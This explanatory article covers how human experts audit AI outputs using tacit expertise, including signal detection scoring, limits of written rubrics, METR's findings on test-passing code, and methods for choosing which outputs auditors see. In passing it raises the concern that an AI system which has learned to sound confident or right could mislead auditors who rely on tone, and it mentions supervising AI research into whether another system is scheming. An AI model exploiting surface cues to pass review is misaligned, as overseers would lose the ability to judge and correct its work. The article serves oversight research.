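# Human auditing of AI outputs with tacit expertise, and how the selection of evidence affects it

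## What is an audit that relies on tacit expertise?

In an audit of AI outputs, a human expert, the auditor, reads what an AI system has produced and judges which outputs are faulty. The outputs may be medical notes, legal drafts, computer code or records of actions the system took on someone's behalf. A fault is any property that makes an output unacceptable, whether or not anyone defined that property in advance. Experts can often tell whether a piece of work is faulty without being able to state the rule or the cues behind their judgment. This ability is called tacit expertise, and some audits depend on it.

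Auditing is narrower than oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight of automated decisions as a person actively monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. An auditor evaluates the decisions, but may have no power to stop the system and may see its outputs weeks after they went out.

Automated grading is another separate activity, in which a program, now often an AI model, scores outputs against a rubric (a written list of criteria). This is cheap and scales to any volume, but the score misses any fault that the rubric's writers didn't think of or couldn't put into words. A model can also learn to grade from examples of human verdicts, without a rubric. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) described this approach for human values, where people who cannot state precise rules may still judge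 particular cases, and a model trained on enough of those judgements could replicate them. Such a model would be an AI auditor, examining outputs in a person's place. But it would still learn from human verdicts, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that people's errors of judgement end up trained into the system.

Take a physician whose hospital uses an AI system to write discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. She has 10,000 of them to audit. In 200 there is a fault that she would recognise but cannot define. Every statement in these 200 agrees with the patient's chart, yet a family doctor who read one would come away with the wrong idea of how ill the patient had been. Pressed for the rule, the physician can only say that the letter doesn't sound like the person who was on the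 ward. A rubric that asks whether the diagnosis, the drugs and the follow-up date are present and correct would pass all 200. (The example is invented, as are its numbers.)

### Knowing more than one can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension*, published in the 1960s and reissued in 2009, starts from "the fact that we can know more than we can tell". His everyday example is that people can recognize a face they know among a million others, but usually cannot say how.

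*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) points out that any description of a person usually fits millions of other people. The problem isn't a lack of vocabulary. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a slide file of 550 facial features, and the composite still served only as one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs pictures of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognised the man only after seeing a film of him walking. Fuchs knew the man well, but the still pictures did not let him use that knowledge.

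Polanyi bases his explanation on two kinds of awareness. A person has focal awareness of what she is attending to, and subsidiary awareness of the clues she relies on to attend to it. When she recognises a friend, she attends *from* his features *to* him. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) explains that some clues lie below the threshold of consciousness, while others are at the edge of attention, where she could look straight at them if she chose. If she does, they stop working as clues. For example, a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself. The damage can be temporary, and Polanyi thought that taking a whole apart deepens one's understanding of it, provided one puts it back together afterwards.

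Medical diagnosis was one of his own examples. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he thought the list was useless to a student who had not learned to apply it at the bedside. Students struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung.

Polanyi argued for tacit knowledge mostly from examples, but he also cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but when questioned they could not say which syllables came before it. This establishes that tacit knowledge exists, but not how much of a working expert's judgement is tacit, which researchers can measure.

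### What has not been written down and what resists writing

"Cannot tell" is ambiguous. Perhaps the physician could define the fault if a patient colleague sat her down for an afternoon, and perhaps no number of afternoons would do it. The sociologist Harry Collins built a classification on this difference. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguishes:

- relational tacit knowledge, which people could describe in principle if someone put in the effort;
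- somatic tacit knowledge, which consists of things the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle;
- collective tacit knowledge, which is the property of a society and which its members draw on, such as the rules of a language or the understanding that gets a cyclist through traffic.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, Collins calls relational knowledge tacit "for no deep reason". It goes unsaid because somebody is keeping a secret or an expert does not realise that the other person needs to hear it. Somatic knowledge can also be made explicit in principle. Polanyi gave the formula for the curve a cyclist must steer to correct a lean, and although no human can ride by it, Collins thought a robot with fast enough reactions might. Collective knowledge is the part that nobody can write out, though Collins carefully limits this claim to "as far as we can foresee".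 He was writing before today's language models, which have learned a good deal of how people use language without anyone writing the rules down for them. The auditor's difficulty remains, because a model can learn a convention without producing a statement of it that she could put in a rubric.

Collins adds that all three kinds look and feel the same to the person who encounters them, and that they mostly occur together. His example of a master baker is the closest to auditing. He argues that machines can take over much of the baker's work, but that judging how far a finished loaf may deviate and still be acceptable is collective knowledge. Judging a discharge summary unacceptable looks much like judging the loaf.

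So the physician's reactions to the 200 summaries may draw on more than one kind of tacit knowledge. Some of it may be relational. For example, the summaries might leave out what the ward team told the family, and nobody has ever asked her whether that matters. Once someone asks, the omission can go in the rubric, and an automated grader can check all 10,000 for it. Some of it may depend on what doctors in her region take a certain phrase to imply, which will be much harder to extract. The two kinds feel alike to her, so she can't separate them by introspection. The practical test is to try writing the fault down and see what the description misses.

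*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* makes the serious objection that Collins's account of tacit knowledge does not ensure that it is knowledge. The objection draws on his early fieldwork among British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. Every scientist who succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had a working one, and none had relied on written sources alone. It later emerged that one electrical lead had to be short. The successful builders had made it short because they were copying a design with a short lead, and none of them knew that it mattered. It is therefore unclear in what sense anybody knew about the lead. Collins's blunt answer to such puzzles is that someone who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, whether or not they know how they do it.

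Collins's answer seems good enough for auditing, but it is easy to forget that it requires the person to actually have the skill. A physician's sense that something is off counts as tacit expertise only if she tends to have it when there is a fault and not otherwise. The strength of the feeling is not evidence of this. When to trust such intuitions is a subject in itself, but the minimum is to record her verdicts and check how often they are right.

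### Why audits of AI need this ability

One reason is that many faults have no agreed definition, and splitting the work into smaller questions does not always produce one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that carry out safety research, where somebody must decide, for instance, how relevant an experiment is to whether another AI system is scheming. Existing schemes for supervising such work split it into subtasks and assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. The paper argues that some subtasks will be just as fuzzy, and that experts will disagree about them. Splitting still helps if each subtask is easier to judge than the whole, but the extent to which this is true is an open question.

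Volume is another reason. If the physician spends three minutes on each summary, 10,000 summaries take 500 hours, or about twelve working weeks. She will not read them all, so she has to apply her expertise to a fraction of them.

The most awkward reason is that the auditor may know less than the system. In 2019 Irving and Askell expected that advanced systems might give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are not obvious. By 2026, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, stated that in many domains the people who give feedback to AI systems can no longer evaluate whether the outputs are correct, helpful or safe. Tacit expertise might remain more useful than explicit knowledge in these cases, since the system may well know more pharmacology than a physician, but she has met the patients. Tacit expertise might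 also fail badly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, notes in its *Cognitive Science* research agenda that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness, and it asks whether AI systems give off similar signals. If a system has learned to sound right, it could mislead an auditor who unknowingly relies on tone.

Several of the same researchers, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues), name five bottlenecks in human supervision, and the physician faces all of them. People's judgements are biased and shift with the context, so her verdict on a summary may depend on the summary she read just before it. People also hold different values and dispute them, and a colleague may think a terse letter is a virtue. They can attend to and get through only so much, and she tires. They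 have trouble reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, but to say that a letter misleads, she has to imagine what the family doctor would have done with a better one. Finally, they struggle to verify work beyond their own expertise, and when the system cites a drug interaction she has never heard of, she cannot check it from memory. Tacit expertise helps most with a problem that is not on this list, finding faults that have no definition, and it is itself subject to the biases in the first bottleneck.

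AISI's agenda also raises two problems for auditors. The first is that an auditor might by default see data that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive to rare failures. AISI wants ways to reduce this effect. The second is that people who audit automated AI research may often be unfamiliar with the code they are reviewing. This is serious for an audit that relies on tacit expertise, because auditors develop a sense of what looks wrong by seeing many normal examples.

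### Keeping score

Two rates describe an auditor's performance. The hit rate is the share of faulty outputs she flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs she flags. Suppose the physician has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If she read all 10,000 summaries, she would flag 160 of the 200 faulty ones and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. She would judge about 95% of the summaries correctly, but about three quarters of her flags would be wrong.

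The culprit is prevalence, the share of faulty outputs in whatever pile she is examining, which here is 2%. Hand her instead a pile of 200 faulty and 200 sound summaries. At the same two rates she flags 160 and 10, and 94% of her flags are right. (This assumes that her rates stay put when the pile changes, which AISI's worry about attention gives some reason to doubt.)

Signal detection theory, which psychologists adapted from work on radar, separates two things that the hit rate mixes together. Imagine that each summary arouses some amount of suspicion in the physician. The amounts for sound summaries form a bell curve around a low value, those for faulty summaries form a bell curve of the same width around a higher one, and the two curves overlap. Sensitivity is how well she tells faulty from sound, which in this picture is the distance between the two peaks. The criterion is how much suspicion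 it takes before she flags a summary. With *z* as the function that turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, the usual measures are:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)
- criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

For the physician *d′* is 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.5, and *c* is about 0.4. A positive *c* means that she leans towards letting things pass. Now hold her sensitivity fixed and move only the criterion:

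| How readily she flags | *c* | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Faulty summaries flagged | Sound summaries flagged | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readily | −0.4 | 95% | 20% | 190 | 1,960 | 9% |
| As supposed above | 0.4 | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Reluctantly | 1.1 | 56% | 1% | 112 | 98 | 53% |

She is equally good at spotting the fault in every row. Warning her to be vigilant raises her catches from 160 to 190 only by making her more suspicious, though a hospital that saw the increase might think she had become a better auditor. Her false alarms reveal the difference, so a hit rate reported alone is little evidence of an auditor's skill.

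Computing either rate requires knowing which summaries are faulty. One way is to mix in seeded cases, outputs whose status is already known. When nobody can define the fault, "known" has to mean something like the considered verdict of several physicians who had the chart and no time limit. AISI's agenda assumes for its purposes that outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory establish. That assumption fails if experts still disagree after taking all the time they want, and the hit rate then measures agreement with whichever experts decided which seeded cases were faulty.

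### Three choices in every audit

Say the physician has five hours, enough for 100 summaries. A selector, which can be a person, a rule or a model, must choose which ones to show her. If it draws them at random, she will see two faulty summaries on average, with about a 13% chance of seeing none. A selector that looks for suspicious summaries might do far better, but nobody has been able to say what fault it should look for. AISI expects audits of potentially dangerous AI systems to work in this order, with automated filters going first and people then confirming any costly action.

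An audit also requires choosing what to show about each output. The physician could get the summary alone, an excerpt, or the summary with the chart. The evidence set is everything she actually sees, including the outputs, any excerpts and any supporting material. Confidentiality may limit this set. AISI suggests using redactors or paraphrasers when auditors are not allowed to read the sensitive original. A paraphrase of a discharge summary could keep every fact but lose whatever made the original sound wrong, which would put the physician in Fuchs's position with the photographs.

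The last choice is what to show next. If the thirtieth summary troubles the physician, the selector could show her the chart, a similar summary, or the same summary with one paragraph rewritten, or let her question the system that wrote it. AISI's open problems include whether people who can query a stronger model become better at telling whether its answers are accurate, and which queries work best. The physician cannot name the fault, but she can ask for more summaries like the thirtieth, and the selector then has to decide how the next one should resemble it.

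## How much of an auditor's judgement can be written down?

The obvious alternative is to write the expert's judgement down as a rubric. The physician lists what makes a discharge summary unacceptable, an AI auditor applies her criteria to all 10,000, and nobody has to rely on her sense that something is wrong with a summary. If this works, it is better than having her read the summaries herself, so it is important to know where it fails.

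### The case for rubrics

Even a poor rubric can be useful. Suppose the best one the physician can write catches only a quarter of the 200 faulty summaries. An AI auditor that applies it to the whole pile would still find 50, whereas she would find about two in the 100 summaries she has time to read. If the AI auditor had the same 5% false-alarm rate as she does, it would flag 540 summaries in all. She could review those in 27 hours, whereas the full pile would take her 500.

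Another advantage of an AI auditor is consistency. It can apply the same criteria to everybody, which human experts struggle to do. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which different markers, and sometimes the same marker at different times, gave different scores to identical student work, even with a detailed rubric. One cause is the halo effect, where a marker's earlier impression of a student influences the next mark.

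Written criteria also make it possible to record the reasons for a judgement. Xu and colleagues built a system that marks practice answers for the main school-leaving qualification in New South Wales. It matches each question to the official syllabus, builds marking criteria from official documents, marks the answer against them and stores the intermediate steps for inspection. An official glossary defines what words like "explain" require, which in this case is cause and effect. A student who disputes a mark can therefore see which criterion the answer failed to meet, whereas nobody can challenge a physician's feeling in that way. In a preliminary evaluation, the marks were comparable to those of human tutors. But exam authorities have spent years writing down what they want, and few hospitals have done that for their letters. Xu and colleagues also concede that experienced teachers judge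 things like the coherence of an argument before they apply any formal criterion, and that current systems capture little of this.

When an expert hasn't stated a criterion, other experts may have already written it down. *EvalAgent* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the web for expert advice on a writing task and turns it into criteria. For example, given a request for an academic talk, it found advice to focus on big-picture questions, which wasn't in the request. Human annotators found the system's criteria less obvious than those a model produced without searching, but also slightly less useful. Unstated criteria that can be found this way are what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge.

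### What gets across in words

How much would remain unwritten after all that effort? The most direct attempt at a measurement is by Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. They took 1,270 concepts, mostly from creative and professional writing, and tested how well one language model could convey each concept to another. The procedure is a guessing game:

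1. One model, the transmitter, receives a prompt that describes a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. It labels a set of texts yes or no.
2. Another model, the receiver, gets the texts and the labels but not the prompt. It writes the prompt that it infers was behind the labels.
3. The transmitter labels new texts twice, once with the original prompt and once with the receiver's version.
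4. The agreement between these two sets of labels measures how much of the concept got across.

The test uses new texts because a receiver can produce words that sound like the rule without being able to apply it. The main measure is the mutual information, *I*(*m*; *m′*), between the labels from the original prompt, *m*, and those from the reconstructed prompt, *m′*. This is the number of bits of information that one set of labels gives about the other. It is zero when the two sets are unrelated, and it cannot exceed the information in *m*, which is at most one bit per text for yes-or-no labels.

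To know what a good score looks like, Spangher and colleagues also planted rules that a simple program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. The level at which their best models transmitted these rules became the benchmark. They then repeated the game with 14 models of different sizes, searching for the best prompt each time, and looked at how transmission changed as the models became more capable. The concepts fell into three classes:

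| Class | Number of concepts | Transmission as models become more capable | Typical concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches | 321 | Levels off, but not clearly below the planted rules | Local patterns, such as the setup and punchline of a joke |
| Rising | 884 | Still climbing at the most capable model in the panel | Structure of a whole text, such as whether a fictional world obeys its own rules |
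| Bounded | 65 | Levels off below the planted rules | Identity and social groups, such as a comedian's persona or a community's in-jokes |

Only 5% of the concepts hit a limit, which seems encouraging for rubrics, but for the 70% in the rising class, the claim is a forecast that better models will reach the benchmark. The bounded class looks more robust than the size of the models in the panel (at most 73 billion parameters) might suggest. Spangher and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than any of the 14 models in the panel, and all 65 concepts stayed below the benchmark.

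People do better on some of these 65 concepts. Spangher and colleagues found published studies of human agreement for 37 of them, and people agreed at least moderately on 28 of those 37. The paper's headline figure, that humans show moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts models struggle with, therefore leaves out the 28 concepts for which they found no study. The highest agreement came almost entirely from trained coders working with a closed codebook, while untrained raters agreed far less. A codebook is a kind of rubric, so these studies can't show that people share the concepts without anything in writing. They suggest that text and training together let people apply concepts more consistently than models can from text alone. On the other 1,205 concepts the pattern reverses. There were human studies for 679 of them, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those, though a single study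 of how experts judge short stories supplies more than a third of the poor results.

Showing an AI auditor a few faulty letters and a few sound ones may not convey what an expert can't put into words. Spangher and colleagues expected labelled examples to help, but they mostly didn't. For 449 concepts they added four labelled examples to the prompt, two of each kind. The average gain was 0.006 bits with the two transmitters that benefited, and the three smaller ones did slightly worse. About 40 concepts improved by more than the noise with each of the two, but only four improved with both, which is about what chance would produce. Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help with the bounded concepts either. The receiver had to write a rule, which would lose anything an example conveys beyond a rule, but a variant in which it could use examples in its own prompt also failed.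 These experiments didn't test Irving and Askell's proposal to train a model on thousands of expert verdicts, which might do better than a handful of examples in a prompt.

These measurements all compare models with each other, so they are only indirect evidence about human experts. A wrong rule also gets full marks if both models apply it in the same way. A limitation that seems more serious for auditing is that all 1,270 concepts came with a name and a short description, so somebody had already put them into words to that extent. The fault the physician objects to has neither. The 5% therefore doesn't estimate how many undefined faults a rubric would fail to capture, and the true share could be much higher. The results are still a hint about where to expect trouble, because the bounded concepts often depend on who wrote a text and who it is for, and her complaint is about how a letter will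 come across to a particular kind of reader.

### Criteria that come from reading the outputs

Even if the physician could put every one of her standards into words, she might not know them until she had read some letters. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners use a tool that helped them write criteria and grade outputs. The standard task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. The paper calls this criteria drift. As one participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading.

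Participants could agree on the wording of a criterion and still mean different things by it. Every participant had a criterion against hashtags in the output. One meant that the system should not extract Nike at all from a tweet containing #Nike, while another wanted Nike in the list without the symbol. The tool gave both the same code, which checked for the symbol and so suited only the second participant.

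Some drift is probably people discovering what they had wanted all along, but some may be people getting used to the system's mistakes. Two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they decided that *most* of the entities being proper nouns would do. The looser standard could be more sensible, but the study had no independent measure of quality, so we can't tell which explanation is right. A physician who writes her rubric after reading 50 slightly misleading letters could likewise get used to what is misleading in them and write a rubric that accepts it.

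The study is small and the models are old. The problem seems to persist in more recent work, although that work doesn't measure drift directly. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 with a university team building a chatbot to advise teachers. The team developed its evaluation criteria with experts in teaching. Recognizing good teaching and specifying it are evidently different skills, because the experts struggled when the team asked them to design criteria. This was partly because they knew little about AI. They also grew tired of the repetitive tasks.

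### Rubrics that do not settle the verdict

A complete list of criteria may still fail to produce a verdict, because criteria can conflict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A describes walking and the bus and mentions the cost, while answer B makes one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria. A passes the first two (names two options, mentions cost) and B passes the last two (selects one option, uses at most 12 words), so the differences between A and B are *x* = (1, 1, −1, −1). With weights of 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15, the weighted sum is +0.4 and A wins. If the large and small weights are swapped, the sum is −0.4 and B wins. The rubric allows both sets of weights, so it doesn't determine a winner. Pan and colleagues propose that an AI auditor should declare a winner only if every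 permitted weighting gives the same one, or if the auditor states the extra assumption it used to decide.

When criteria conflict, AI auditors often neither withhold a verdict nor state the assumption that decided it. In one test, Pan and colleagues gave six models the exact pass-or-fail results and told them to withhold a verdict whenever the criteria conflicted. Depending on the model, they still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. Whenever a model's pick didn't depend on the order of the answers, it chose the answer that passed more criteria, a rule the instructions had explicitly banned. Models that reason before answering violated the instructions in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But when GPT-6.1-sol, a newer model, had to judge the actual texts and nobody had specified the trade-offs, it left its deciding assumption unstated in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. This weakens one of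 the best arguments for rubrics, that they record the reasons for a verdict, because the record can look complete while omitting the reason that decided the case.

The physician can fix some of this by stating trade-offs, for instance that no amount of brevity makes up for a misleading impression. If she can't give weights, she can compare pairs of letters, and her choices will narrow down what the weights could be. But people also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, as Pan and colleagues found in a set of human ratings called MultiPref. They calculated a winner from each rater's own scores on the separate criteria, but only when no criterion favoured the other answer. This winner contradicted the rater's overall choice in 0.6% of cases. When they used the average scores of other raters instead, the figure rose to 28.8% on the same 2,707 comparisons. So when the criteria don't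 conflict, people's verdicts almost always follow from their own scores, but those scores differ from person to person. Much of the expertise seems to be in applying a criterion such as "helpful", and naming the criterion in a rubric doesn't explain how to apply it.

### Code that passes its tests

Software is the best place to see how much this matters in practice, because programmers write down a lot of what they want as automated tests, which run the code and check that it does the right thing. A project's maintainers then decide whether to merge (accept) a proposed change into the project.

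The research organisation METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has compared the two standards twice. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the comparison rests on those four cases. None of the four had adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one.

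The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is much stronger. Four maintainers of three well-known projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR reached this figure after correcting for the maintainers' verdicts on 47 human-written changes included in the review. The projects had accepted all 47 years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the 47 as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable, so the disagreement was mostly about the last improvements needed. Even so, the rejections are a reason not to treat an expert's verdict as the truth.

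The gap may now be smaller than these results suggest. The newest model in the follow-up was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. Tests can also reject sound code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write a test to check one particular change, and it can then be too strict for other valid solutions. METR looked for this problem in a small sample and found it in only 1 of 27 tasks.

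Someone could have written down much of what the tests missed, but hadn't. Missing documentation can be described, for example, and METR's own reviewers in 2025 worked from a list of five kinds of failure. The maintainers also rejected some code because it didn't solve the problem, which a better test might have caught. Their code quality category includes broken house rules, which a program can check, but it also includes code that is verbose or awkward to maintain, and there the maintainers' verdicts are harder to replace.

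### Drawing out the cues

If much of an expert's judgement could be written down but hasn't been, we would benefit from a better way to elicit it than asking her for the rule. Two older techniques from psychology don't require her to state the rule.

The clinical psychologist George Kelly described the repertory grid in *The Psychology of Personal Constructs* (1955), where he used it to learn how his clients saw the people in their lives. It works just as well with letters such as discharge summaries. An interviewer shows the physician three summaries and asks how two of them are alike but differ from the third. She might say that two "let you see how worried we were" and the other "sounds routine". Kelly called such a contrast a construct. The physician then rates all the summaries on a scale from one end of the contrast to the other. The interviewer repeats the process with three more summaries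 until she stops coming up with new contrasts. The result is a table with a column for each summary and a row for each construct.

If she has already said which summaries are faulty, the interviewer can look for rows that match her verdicts and treat those rows as candidates for the rubric. It is better to collect the verdicts first, because asking experts for reasons can make their judgement worse. The interviewer still needs to test each candidate, much as Spangher and colleagues did between models, by giving a colleague only the description and checking whether he sorts new letters the way the auditor does. The grid can only bring out contrasts that are present in the set, so if every letter sounds routine, she may never mention that quality.

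Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s from their studies of firefighters and other people who make decisions under pressure. The interviewer asks an expert to recall a particular incident in which her skill made a difference. She tells the story once, then they go back over it to establish a timeline and mark the points where her understanding of the situation changed or she made a choice. At each point, the interviewer asks what she noticed, what she expected to happen next and what else she considered. The interviewer ends with hypothetical questions, such as what a less experienced colleague would have missed.

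Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported the best-known use of it in a 1993 article in *Advances in Nursing Science*. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could often tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. They could not at first explain how, but when interviewers took them through specific cases, they described a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Klein explains in *Sources of Power* (1998) that adults with an infection tend to become irritable, while premature babies become less so. A baby who has cried at every weighing and then one day doesn't is a cause for alarm. The nurses often reacted to several faint signs together, each of which meant little alone. Later work turned the cues into training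 material for new nurses.

So the nurses' intuition was largely relational knowledge, and a few hours of good questions got much of it onto paper. The same might be true of the physician's. But a blood test eventually showed whether the baby was infected, so the nurses and the interviewers could tell which hunches had been right. The physician rarely gets such feedback, because a family doctor who gets the wrong idea from a discharge summary rarely rings the hospital to say so. The physician could describe her cues just as fluently, but nobody would know which of them to put in the rubric until someone had checked them against letters that had actually misled a reader.

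## Which outputs should the auditor see?

The physician can read 100 of the 10,000 summaries, and a selector has to choose them. It could show her as many faulty summaries as possible, so that she can work out what is wrong with them, or a representative sample, so that she can estimate how common the fault is. These aims conflict because a set chosen to contain many faults is a poor basis for estimating how common they are among all 10,000.

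### Random and stratified samples

Drawing a random sample doesn't require knowing what the fault looks like, which helps when nobody can define it. It also gives the physician plenty of ordinary letters for comparison. But she will see only about two faulty ones, and she might dismiss two slightly odd letters as chance. To see ten, she would have to read about 500 letters, which takes 25 hours.

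A stratified sample divides the pile into groups, or strata, and draws from each. Suppose 80 of the letters come from a hospice ward. A random 100 would include fewer than one of them on average, but a stratified sample can guarantee five. The physician could then notice that a reassuring phrase that is harmless after a hip replacement is misleading in a hospice letter. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of transcripts of AI agents at work, uses strata when people check its evidence, so that reviewers see rare categories of event and not only "frequent, easy cases".

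Strata can also depend on how well an output scored. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on 300 tasks, using different models in different harnesses (the programs that connect models to their tools). For each combination of model and harness, it draws 80 runs for closer inspection, 20 that earned full marks and 60 that did not, and it tries to include at least two runs of every type of task. A model classifies these runs, but a human auditor could use the same sample. *Harness-Bench* also records each run's probability of selection, which is needed to generalize from the sample to all the runs.

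### Cases that a screen flags

A screen is a selector that flags suspicious outputs. It doesn't need a definition of the fault, since a crude proxy may be enough, such as a short letter about a patient who had a long hospital stay. Suppose 200 of 10,000 letters are faulty, and the screen flags 1,000 letters, including 150 of the faulty ones. If the physician reads 100 flagged letters, she will see about 15 faulty ones, compared with about two in 100 letters chosen at random. Fifteen is enough to start comparing them, perhaps with a repertory grid.

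But the letters share some features only because the screen selected for them. All 15 are short letters about long stays, so she could easily conclude that brevity is the problem, and she would never see a long letter that misleads in the same way. Mixing in some unflagged letters helps her test that theory.

### Typical cases and outliers

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, argue that typical examples rarely convey what a complex collection is like. People also need to see examples that the typical ones fail to represent. Kim and colleagues call the typical examples prototypes and the others criticisms, and their method for choosing both is MMD-critic. It requires a function *k* that measures how similar two outputs are. To represent *n* outputs *x* by *m* prototypes *z*, it looks for the prototypes that minimise

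MMD² = (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) − (2/*mn*) Σ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity among the prototypes, and it penalises near-duplicates. The middle term is twice the average similarity between prototypes and outputs, so it rewards prototypes that resemble many outputs. The last term is the same whichever prototypes are chosen. As *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) explains, the method starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the output that reduces the total most. The criticisms then come from the regions that the prototypes represent worst.

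Outliers are useful because they draw attention to what the ordinary cases share. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied MMD-critic to pictures of aeroplanes and concluded that the usual plane is in the sky, because many of the outliers, or "criticisms", showed planes on a white background. Someone who saw only the usual planes might never think about the background. Similarly, one unusual letter that mentions how frightened the patient was could make the physician realise that none of the others do.

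The evidence that this helps people is mixed. *SAMOSA* (2025) reports that people in a pilot study by Kim and colleagues classified examples most accurately after seeing both prototypes and criticisms. But in a later study in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), people scored 50.64 with MMD-critic's prototypes and criticisms and 53.18 with its prototypes alone, a difference too small to mean much. They did better, at 57.06, when the prototypes were images that a classifier still got right after ten tiny, deliberately misleading changes, and the criticisms were images that it got wrong after one. So it matters which outliers people see, and choosing them for being unlike the other outputs may not be the best method.

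A selector that sends the auditor only outliers could also hide a fault in the discharge summaries. A summary that doesn't sound like the patient may be bland and generic, which would make it one of the most typical.

### Clusters

A selector can also sort the outputs into clusters of similar ones and show the auditor a few from each. In the best-known example, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier that was very good at recognising horses in a standard set of 9,963 photographs. They used heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to a decision. On some horse pictures, the heatmap was brightest over a small source tag in the corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's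 score for "horse" fell sharply, and when they added one to a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around it.

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest.
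2. Group the heatmaps by similarity, using a method that also indicates how many distinct groups there are.
3. Have a person look at the groups and judge whether each one reflects a sensible way of deciding.

SpRAy found four groups among the horse pictures. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it relied on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other.

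The aeroplanes are better evidence for clustering than the source tag, which single heatmaps had already revealed. A second classifier, a neural network, needed square images, so the researchers had padded the pictures at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of object by hand and missed this, but SpRAy revealed it. Perhaps a bright border looks like noise until you see it on a whole group of heatmaps. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the related point that examining individual heatmaps can't establish that a model consistently avoids such tricks. It describes a test of SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, in which the method separated the zeros that the model recognised by colour from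 those it recognised by shape.

Clusters suit an auditor with tacit expertise because she can object to a whole group without saying what its members share. But the result depends on what the selector clusters. SpRAy groups heatmaps, which show how the classifier decided. A selector that groups discharge summaries by their wording may separate cardiology from orthopaedics and scatter the 200 faulty ones across both. A cluster also needs enough members to stand out, so clustering is a poor way to find a fault that occurs only five times.

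### Covering as much as possible with a few outputs

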